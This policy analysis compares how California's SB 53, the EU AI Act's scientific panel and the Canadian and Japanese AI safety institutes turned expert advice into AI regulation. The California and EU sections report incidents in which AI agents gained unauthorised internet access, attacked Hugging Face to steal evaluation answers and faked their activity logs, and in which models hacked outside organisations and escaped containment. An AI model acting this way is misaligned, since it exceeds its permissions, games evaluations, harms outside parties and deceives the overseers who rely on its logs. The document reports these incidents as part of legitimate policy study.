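State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Developers would have needed annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

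In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any rules to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

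He asked three people to lead that work: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), set no date for a report but committed Newsom to working with the Legislature on the subject in its next session. Advice that came after summer 2025 would therefore probably have been too late.

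### Nine months from request to report

Newsom chose the three leads, and Stanford and Berkeley had already been working with the state under his 2023 executive order on AI. The leads then recruited colleagues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors, including the leads, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. Drawing on these institutions saved months of recruitment but left the group without a representative of a union or a consumer organisation.

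Neither the governor's announcement nor the report's account of its origins mentions a state budget for the group. The authors worked in a personal capacity, and their employers presumably covered most of the cost through their salaries. This made the group cheap and quick to set up, but few governments could rely on such rich institutions to lend them two dozen researchers.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, less than six months after the veto. Its 24 outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical of them. More than 60 people and organisations then sent comments, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them.

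The group revised the report in response to the comments and new evidence. It added companies' warnings that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons, strengthened its criticism of thresholds based on computing power, and paid more attention to companies' internal use of AI. The final report came out on 17 June 2025. The process took a little under nine months, about as long as Australia's industry department worked on a shortlist for its Advisory Body.

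### Evidence from tobacco, oil and the internet

The report's central idea is "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, but it should also make them disclose those practices and allow outsiders to check their claims. The group supported this with three main case studies:

- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they emphasised doubt. They lobbied successfully for the first American warning label, in 1966, to be a single line.
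- **Energy.** ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately, while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given governments the evidence earlier.
- **The internet.** Engineers designed the early network for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines within a day, but many of the underlying weaknesses remained when the network became commercial.

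The tobacco and energy cases show that a company can hide a risk it has measured. They are less useful for risks that nobody has measured yet, because a developer cannot disclose what its tests have missed. Some commenters thought the comparison was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The group kept the cases but wrote that it was not suggesting AI companies had the same motives. It also gave shorter examples of rules that had worked without ruining an industry, such as building codes and seat belt requirements.

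### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found that the bill adopted key elements of the report. The committee's analysis lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents, so readers can compare the advice with the law.

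| Subject | The group's advice | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose safety and security practices, testing, data sources and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Mostly adopted; data sources and later effects left out |
| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any | Weakened; protection for researchers left out |
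| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protects employees responsible for critical safety risks, including when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Subjects adopted; coverage narrowed |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers and voluntary for users; narrow at first, with regular review | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life; the public may also report | Adopted, with a very narrow definition |
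| Thresholds | Do not use computing power alone; avoid general measures of company size; allow for updates | 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Mostly contrary to the advice |

The law departs most from the report on third-party assessment. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. They also left out a "safe harbour" to protect outside researchers, who risk a ban or a lawsuit if they test a model in ways that the company's terms of service forbid. Yet the report's tobacco and energy cases are mainly arguments for checking what companies disclose.

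SB 53 contains some means of verification. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. But legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

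In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), the San Francisco Public Press also criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for whistleblower protection. An engineer who notices a danger in a product they work on may not be covered, because the new protection is for staff whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous decision may be legal and so fall outside that law.

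The law's thresholds conflict with both the report and Newsom's reasoning for the veto. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against measures of company size because small firms can build influential models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, but he then signed a law that selects models by computing power and reserves its strictest duties for rich companies. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final text only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature.

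*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, makes the more basic objection that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in its own model. This is slightly too strong, because a large developer must follow its published framework, including any promise to reduce risks. But the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The working group had not recommended a general duty to reduce risks either.

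### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. One benefit of the law is that outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published promise it now had a legal duty to keep, but much depends on how a company words its promises.

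A more serious test of the law came that summer, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation gained unauthorised access to the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, to try to steal the answers to the evaluation. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, Mission Local reported. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

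Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so this category arguably applied. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, considered it "far from clear" whether the incident triggered any of the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois.

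The working group is partly responsible for this gap, because it recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports. But it also suggested that policymakers consider letting agencies expand the criteria, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no such power. Legislators narrowed the definition further by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. This excludes near misses in those categories, which are often the most useful incidents to report because they reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

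Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, but nobody can know how officials would have applied a law that never took effect, and he was running for Congress at the time. OpenAI's response is more telling, because the company had opposed SB 1047 but asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attorney general announced an investigation into the attack.

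At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. This is a serious criticism of a law meant to produce evidence, but it may be early to judge, since the first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

The law has had more visible influence on other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study written in part by several contributors to the original report, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

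### Why the advice reached the statute book

The group had a legislator ready to use its work. On the day of the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said he looked forward to engaging with the group in the Legislature the following year. He introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. The bill originally contained protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding provisions on transparency and incident reporting. The report could be used quickly because a bill on the same subject was already halfway through the Legislature.

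The advice also went to a specific person, Governor Newsom, who had publicly asked for it. He had rejected SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, and his own advisers had now supplied one. If he had vetoed a much milder bill that drew on their work, he would have had to explain why he had asked for their advice. California had no formal duty to respond to the report, but the bill had much the same effect because Newsom had to decide whether to sign it.

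The wording of the advice seems to have mattered less. Bommasani and colleagues declined to argue for or against any particular bill and often listed options for policymakers to consider. For example, they recommended mandatory incident reporting without setting a deadline or a final list of incidents. Wiener and his colleagues supplied those details, including the 15-day deadline. The US commission on AI and national security had needed to write its own legal text to make Congress's job easier, but an expert group can leave more of that work to a legislator who is already drafting a bill.

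### Did the bargain come first?

A sceptic could argue that Newsom and Wiener would have settled on a weaker bill without the report, and that it merely gave them a respectable reason. The order of events partly supports this. Newsom committed to guardrails in his veto message, before the group existed. Wiener introduced SB 53 ten weeks before the draft report, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, about three weeks before the final report, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The main ideas also predated the report. SB 1047 had already aimed to make safety practices more transparent, and leading developers had voluntarily promised to publish safety plans.

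The bill's contents at each stage suggest otherwise. The version that the Senate passed in May, by 37 votes to none, lacked the transparency and incident-reporting duties. Wiener added these after the final report and said that he had drawn on it. In September, the Senate approved the bill with duties for developers by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. So the report came before the provisions that made the bill controversial, though Wiener could have planned to add them all along.

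The September amendments are better evidence for the sceptic, because the working group's advice usually lost when it met organised opposition. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. The amendments removed audits, protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update definitions, even though the working group's report gave legislators reasons to keep each of them.

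The report made a law on frontier models acceptable to a governor who had just vetoed one, though it probably gave Wiener few ideas he did not already have. It influenced whether California passed a law more than how strict the law was. Newsom's signing statement resembles the report in its wording. Bommasani and colleagues had hoped California could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders", and Newsom wrote of "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

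### The members' links to industry

Li was an awkward choice for a neutral adviser. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The report's author list gives her Stanford position but not her company. Cuéllar's link to the industry came nearly fourteen months after the final report, when Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, according to Reuters (Dastin, 2026). Anthropic had supported SB 53 and has to comply with it.

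There is no sign that Cuéllar was discussing a job with Anthropic while he worked on the report, and the reviewers included prominent critics of the industry. The report also asked for more than companies were willing to accept, and legislators had to remove much of what it asked for to satisfy the industry's lobbyists. This suggests that the report was not written to please developers.

This defence is good but incomplete, because bias can also affect what a group leaves out. The report's eight principles don't include a licence for frontier models, a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047, or a state power to stop a release. The group may have left these out because it thought the evidence was too weak, or because Newsom had just rejected a stricter bill. Readers could judge this more easily if the report had listed each author's financial interests, a list the group could have compiled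 in a few days.

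## The European Union's scientific panel: advice with legal effect

Sixty outside experts advise the European Union on enforcing the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. If a majority of them vote to warn officials about a model, the officials have two weeks to decide whether to act. No panel in the Australian, British or American cases had a comparable power. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, took 22 months to appoint the experts, and by early December 2026 it had not announced any warnings from them. By then, thirteen other experts with no formal power had long since finished the code of practice that most leading developers signed.

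### The AI Office and its advisers

The Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Three bodies advise the Office or help oversee its work.

| Body | Members | Main job | Hold over the AI Office |
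|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (Article 68) | Up to 60 independent experts | Advice on the risks, classification and testing of general-purpose models | Can send an alert on which the Office must decide |
| Advisory forum (Article 67) | Companies, civil society groups and academics, with permanent seats for some EU agencies and standards bodies | Advice on the whole Act, including technical standards | None |
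| AI Board (Article 65) | One representative of each member state | Coordination between countries | The Office must inform it before acting on an alert, but it has no veto |

The Commission appointed the panel and the forum on the same day (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The forum has 174 members (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). A body that large is probably better at showing the Commission who objects to a proposal than at agreeing on one. In November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs, one for its commercial members and one for the rest, and was still discussing whether to start with AI companions or AI agents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

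Keeping the two bodies apart is sensible because companies can argue their case in the forum without sitting among the experts who judge their models. The American board on AI and critical infrastructure, by contrast, included both chief executives and academics.

### Who can sit on the panel

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses panel members after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. Candidates need up-to-date expertise in AI or its effects, which can include fundamental rights as well as computer science.

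The Commission must also balance nationalities. It should appoint one to three people from each country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), provided that suitable candidates apply. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The minimum of one per country takes up only 30 of the 60 seats, which limits how far geography can override quality. The members listed on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include people from all 27 EU countries and 11 from outside the European Economic Area, among them Yoshua Bengio of Canada. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland.

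During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. California's working group did not publish any. The employment restriction does not cover past jobs, so Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, can be a member. The regulation also has no cooling-off period, so a member could join a developer immediately after leaving the panel.

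Pay is a weaker part of the panel's design. The Commission pays members only for work that the AI Office has requested, and only those it appoints as rapporteur (the lead author) or contributor. Members can also start an alert on their own initiative, which is the work where their independence from the Office matters most, but they receive only expenses for it.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's formal warning is called a "qualified alert", and the European Commission's *Article 90* contains the legal text. An alert goes through these steps:

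1. **Grounds.** Members must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk".
2. **Vote.** A simple majority of the panel's members must agree, which means 31 if all 60 seats are full.
3. **Contents.** The alert gives a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure system.
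4. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
5. **Follow-up.** Before using its powers, the Office informs the AI Board. If it goes ahead, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

The systemic-risk ground matters because it determines which duties a developer has. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also classify a model that used less computation if it has equivalent abilities. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering.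 An alert could bring a small but dangerous model under these stricter rules, which addresses one of Governor Newsom's objections to California's first bill.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three graduated powers that the Office can use after an alert. The Office can demand documents and information. It can evaluate the model, either itself or through outside experts, who may come from the panel. It can also require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

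The Office does not have to take any of these steps, because Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Recital 163, in the Act's explanatory preamble, uses stronger language, referring to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but it is not binding. The Office must give reasons if it refuses to request information for the panel, but the regulation does not require them when the Office closes an alert. The panel can therefore force a decision by a deadline, but not a public explanation, which a full duty to respond would require.

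### A hypothetical alert

Suppose a company releases a model called Larch in early 2027. A panel member finds that Larch can break into scheduling software that hospitals in nine EU countries use. In its published risk assessment, the company rated this kind of attack as beyond the model's abilities.

A panel member may want to see a company's own test results. If the panel is already working on a relevant task, its rapporteur can ask the AI Office to request them, provided that at least 20 of the 60 members agree. The Office has two weeks to weigh the panel's need against the company's trade secrets. If it refuses because the panel can finish its task without the results, the members can still send an alert based on the evidence they have.

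On 1 March, 33 members vote in favour, and the panel sends the alert that day, identifying the company's contact, describing the tests and explaining why an attack could disrupt hospitals across the EU. On 10 March the Office asks for the full records of the tests, which the panel supplies on 20 March. The two-week limit for a decision starts only once the alert is complete, so the Office has until 3 April, almost five weeks after the panel sent the alert. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask for more information.

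The Office informs the AI Board and orders the company to hand over its test results. The results cover an older version of the software, so the Office hires two outside specialists to test Larch. The specialists confirm the panel's finding, and the Office requires the company to block such attacks. If the company does not, the Commission could restrict the model and fine the company.

Neither Article 90 nor the regulation sets a deadline for the stages after 3 April. The company would have a chance to respond, could challenge a decision in court, and might release Larch's successor before the case ended. The alert would still be useful because the same tests could be run on the successor, but alerts are poorly suited to stopping an attack already under way.

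If the Office decided on 3 April to close the alert, the panel's members could not publish confidential evidence to pressure it, but they could collect new evidence and vote on another alert.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the articles on the panel, the forum, the Board or the alert. The Office's powers over general-purpose models also stayed the same.

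The amendment gave the Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can inspect a company's premises and copy its records. The same officials handle the panel's alerts, and may now have less time for them. The amendment also entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who negotiate the EU's budget can still give it less than it needs.

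### Twenty-two months from law to panel

| Step | Date | Time since the Act entered into force |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | – |
| The Commission adopts the panel's rules | 7 March 2025 | 7 months |
| Applications open | 16 June 2025 | 10½ months |
| Applications close | 14 September 2025 | 13½ months |
| The Commission appoints the members | 1 June 2026 | 22 months |
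| Special meeting on loss of control | 9 October 2026 | 26 months |
| First meeting in person | 23 November 2026 | Almost 28 months |

The panel's first regular meeting, held online, also came after the June 2026 appointments, at least 22 months after the Act. Even America's National AI Advisory Committee had members after 15 months.

The delay built up over several stages. The Commission took seven months to write the rules and another three to publish its call for applications, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). After applications closed, it took eight and a half months to choose the members. Checking 60 people for conflicts of interest while balancing 30 nationalities is slow, but the Commission could have started this work earlier because the Act's articles on the panel had applied since August 2025.

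The delay did less harm to the alert than these figures suggest, because the Commission could not compel a developer to do anything until August 2026, when the panel had been in place for two months. The greater harm was missing the advice the panel could have given on testing and classification during the first ten months of developers' duties. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, and the Commission had no panel to consult about the model.

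### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel had its first clear influence without issuing an alert. In autumn 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed these incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and the prospect of AI improving itself.

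The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel's experts had been in office for only a few months, but their advice was easy to use because the Office was already preparing the requests and needed to know what to ask.

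The panel might have achieved this modest result without any legal power. By early December the Commission had published no alert or formal opinion from the panel. An alert could be confidential, since the regulation requires the Commission to publish most opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. A confidential alert seems unlikely, however, because the members were still deciding the scope of their initial work at their November meeting.

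The investigation also raised a legal doubt that could limit the effect of future alerts. Euronews reported uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If the Act doesn't apply to a model before its release, the Office might have no power to act on a danger that the panel has correctly identified. The EU insists that the Act is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face heavy fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). That response doesn't settle when those duties begin.

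### Filling the AI Office

Enforcement also depends on enough staff to check what developers report. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

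The Office has some of that capacity. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But 140 was already the Commission's target when it announced the Office's structure in May 2024. Britain's institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the Office has people in its safety unit, though it can test a company's models only if the company agrees.

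The Commission has struggled most visibly to fill the post of lead scientific adviser, whose job is to ensure that the Office evaluates models to a high scientific standard. It announced the post in May 2024 and was still looking for someone a year later. Its recruitment rules make such searches harder because EU staff must normally be EU citizens, which excludes most people at American and British AI companies, and because the pay scales were not designed to compete with those companies. The Office lacks the British institute's exemptions from normal hiring rules.

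The panel partly makes up for this, because up to a fifth of its members can come from outside the European Economic Area. The Office can ask Bengio for advice even though it would have trouble employing him. But part-time experts cannot replace permanent testers, so the Office's own staff will limit how effective an alert can be. In October 2026, an ally of the Commission's president criticised the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

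### The thirteen chairs who wrote the code

The AI Office had moved much faster on its code of practice for general-purpose models. The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the code explains how to meet them, including what a risk assessment should contain. The Office invited experts to apply as chairs on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and named 13 chairs and vice-chairs two months later. They included Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, who later helped lead the writing of California's report.

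The chairs ran four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Almost 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March, and after each one they collected written comments, held meetings and rewrote the text. They also held separate workshops with the model developers. Campaigners complained that these workshops gave developers privileged access, and companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act.

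Participants could comment, but the chairs decided what to change. This was probably the most important feature of the process, because 1,000 participants with opposing interests would not have agreed on a text. It also meant that the code's legitimacy depended heavily on the 13 people who drafted it.

They finished the code on 10 July 2025, about nine months after their appointment and ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the roughly two dozen companies that signed it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

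Signing is voluntary, and the code has "limited legal effect", according to the preamble to the 2026 amendment to the Act. Signatories are not presumed to comply with the Act, but they can rely on the code to help show that they do. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show in another way that it meets its duties. The amendment also removed the Commission's power, which it had never used, to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

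### Was the legal power worth the wait?

So far the chairs have influenced guardrails more than the panel has. They wrote the document that most leading developers have agreed to follow, and finished it before applications to join the panel closed.

The chairs' work mattered because the Act had already imposed duties on developers, and companies wanted to know how to meet them before August 2025, so it does not show that experts do better without legal force. Without those duties, the code would have been another set of voluntary principles, and fewer companies would probably have spent months arguing over its wording. The Act also gave the chairs a deadline, which they missed by only ten weeks, but it set no deadline for appointing the panel.

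The panel's power to issue alerts is most useful when the AI Office is reluctant to act. The Commission negotiates with the United States over trade and wants companies to invest in Europe, so it could have reasons to avoid acting against an American developer. A majority of the panel could present its evidence to the Office and require a decision within two weeks of a complete alert. Even if the panel rarely votes for an alert, the possibility may encourage the Office to consult members earlier. There is no evidence of this yet, and the effect would be weaker if the Office closed an alert without explaining why.

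Four of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) now also sit on the panel. Their knowledge of the code should help the panel notice when a developer falls short of it, but they may be slower to notice faults in the code itself.

Much of the delay came from setting up a new body, so the Commission should not need 22 months again. The members' terms end around June 2028, and the first selection took almost a year from the opening of applications to the appointments. The Commission would therefore have to open the next call by about June 2027 to be sure of avoiding a gap. Renewing most of the current members would be faster but would leave fewer places for people who understand the models of 2028.

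## Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore: four kinds of host organisation

Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all opened AI safety institutes in 2024, each in a different kind of host organisation. None has the EU scientific panel's power to force officials to make a decision, so their usefulness depends heavily on the people, money and contacts their hosts provide. In April 2026 Japanese officials concluded that their institute could not yet test AI models by itself. South Korea's institute has a legal basis, but in September it had only six technical evaluators.

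| | Canada | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Innovation department, with two research bodies | Public agency for information technology | State research institute | University centre |
| Opened | November 2024 | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Government decision |
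| Money | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million for expansion | ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget | Well below Japan's | S$50 million over five years for wider work on digital trust |
| Staff | Unclear | About 30, with a target of 200 | Six technical evaluators | Unclear |
| Answers to | Innovation department | A council of ministries led by the Cabinet Office | Science ministry | University, and the public bodies that fund it |

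### Canada: one institute in three organisations

The Canadian institute began with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada leads the institute and draws on outside bodies for research, according to the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, runs government-directed projects. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran much of the national AI strategy, supports projects that researchers propose.

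This arrangement let the institute work with academics who would never join a government department, and Canada did not have to build a laboratory. It is less suited to urgent questions, because a minister cannot use a grant programme to find out within a week whether a new model is dangerous. Researchers who choose their own topics may also not study the ones a regulator needs.

The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported at the launch that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that officials had not decided which risks to check for or whether to seek access to them before release.

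The research bodies also do other work for the government. The federal programme that funded the institute also gave the National Research Council C$100 million to help smaller businesses build and use AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers. That is twice the institute's original budget. CIFAR depends on the government renewing its funding. By May 2026 it had committed the last C$24 million of a C$162.2 million fund for AI professors while it waited for a new national strategy, The Logic (2026) reported. That fund is separate from the institute's budget but pays for the kind of researcher the institute relies on.

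The UK institute is the clearest user of the Canadian institute's resources. In July 2025 the two became partners in funding alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025), which gave British officials more money to award through their Alignment Project. This changed which research could go ahead, but the Canadian institute contributed money rather than advice. There is no clear public example of a Canadian ministry, regulator or company changing a decision because of the institute's tests.

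### Canada's thirty-day task force

In September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed an AI Strategy Task Force to advise on a new national strategy within about thirty days. The members came from industry, universities and civil society. Each took a theme and consulted their own contacts on it, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force*. One theme was safe systems and public trust, and others included research and talent, adoption, commercialisation and attracting investment (Government of Canada, 2025).

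Canada already had a standing Advisory Council on AI, whose co-chair, Diane Gutiw of the technology company CGI, joined the task force. A standing council should be able to advise at short notice, so it is odd that the government needed a temporary panel for the kind of question the council is supposed to answer. The government may have wanted a wider range of members or a more visible process.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the membership "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies", CKOM reported. She thought a national strategy should pay more attention to AI's risks to culture, the environment and workers. Her criticism was more serious because members had only a month to consult people. In that time they would mostly call people they already knew, so a panel with many industry members would probably hear mainly from industry.

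The members did not all think alike, however. A column in The Logic described a group of "more regulation-minded types" among them, one of whom called a C$240 million federal deal to buy computing for the AI company Cohere "a dumb, dumb deal". The columnist also thought the government's questions to members showed real concern about risk. One was how to keep Canadian research both competitive and ethical. Such questions allow cautious answers, but they are too broad to produce a recommendation with a named actor and a threshold.

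The government published a summary of the advice on 2 February 2026. It combined the views of 28 task force members, one more than press reports had counted in October, with responses from over 11,000 members of the public. The law firm Baker McKenzie identified themes including safety-focused research, transparent governance with risk-based regulation, and computing infrastructure under Canadian control. The strategy had still not appeared by 21 May, more than six months after the members finished, so the government could have given them another month or two without delaying it.

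The strategy, *AI for All*, provides C$50 million to expand the Canadian institute, with an emphasis on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. If all of this is new money, it doubles the institute's original funding. According to the strategy, the public also needs clearer ways to tell which AI systems are safe to use.

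These measures match the advice on safety research and transparency, but the match does not prove that the task force caused them. The government had merged the task force members' views with thousands of others, and officials running an institute would probably have asked for more money anyway. The strategy less clearly adopted the advice on risk-based regulation, and passing a law that companies oppose is much harder than expanding an existing institute.

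### Japan: twelve ministries and thirty staff

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. It could start quickly because its secretariat was placed in an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which has since changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee IPA. A council led by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, sets the institute's policy direction.

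Twelve ministries and agencies, from defence to agriculture, take part in Japan's AI Safety Institute, along with five technical organisations (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). This gives the institute a contact in almost every part of government that might use its advice. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at Sompo, an insurance company. The second job divides her time, but it is a smaller conflict of interest than a job at an AI developer would be, because an insurer uses AI but does not develop frontier models.

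In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information. It says it struggles to respond quickly because it has many organisations involved and several layers of governance. It also has difficulty recruiting, partly because of limits on how the state can pay its staff.

The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper on strengthening Japan's AI safety institute, says the institute lacks the staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself. The institute was meant to coordinate the national laboratories but in practice only uses their results. It had also not checked models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. The paper attributes these shortcomings to a shortage of people and money, and concludes that the institute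 had ended up producing only guides for companies.

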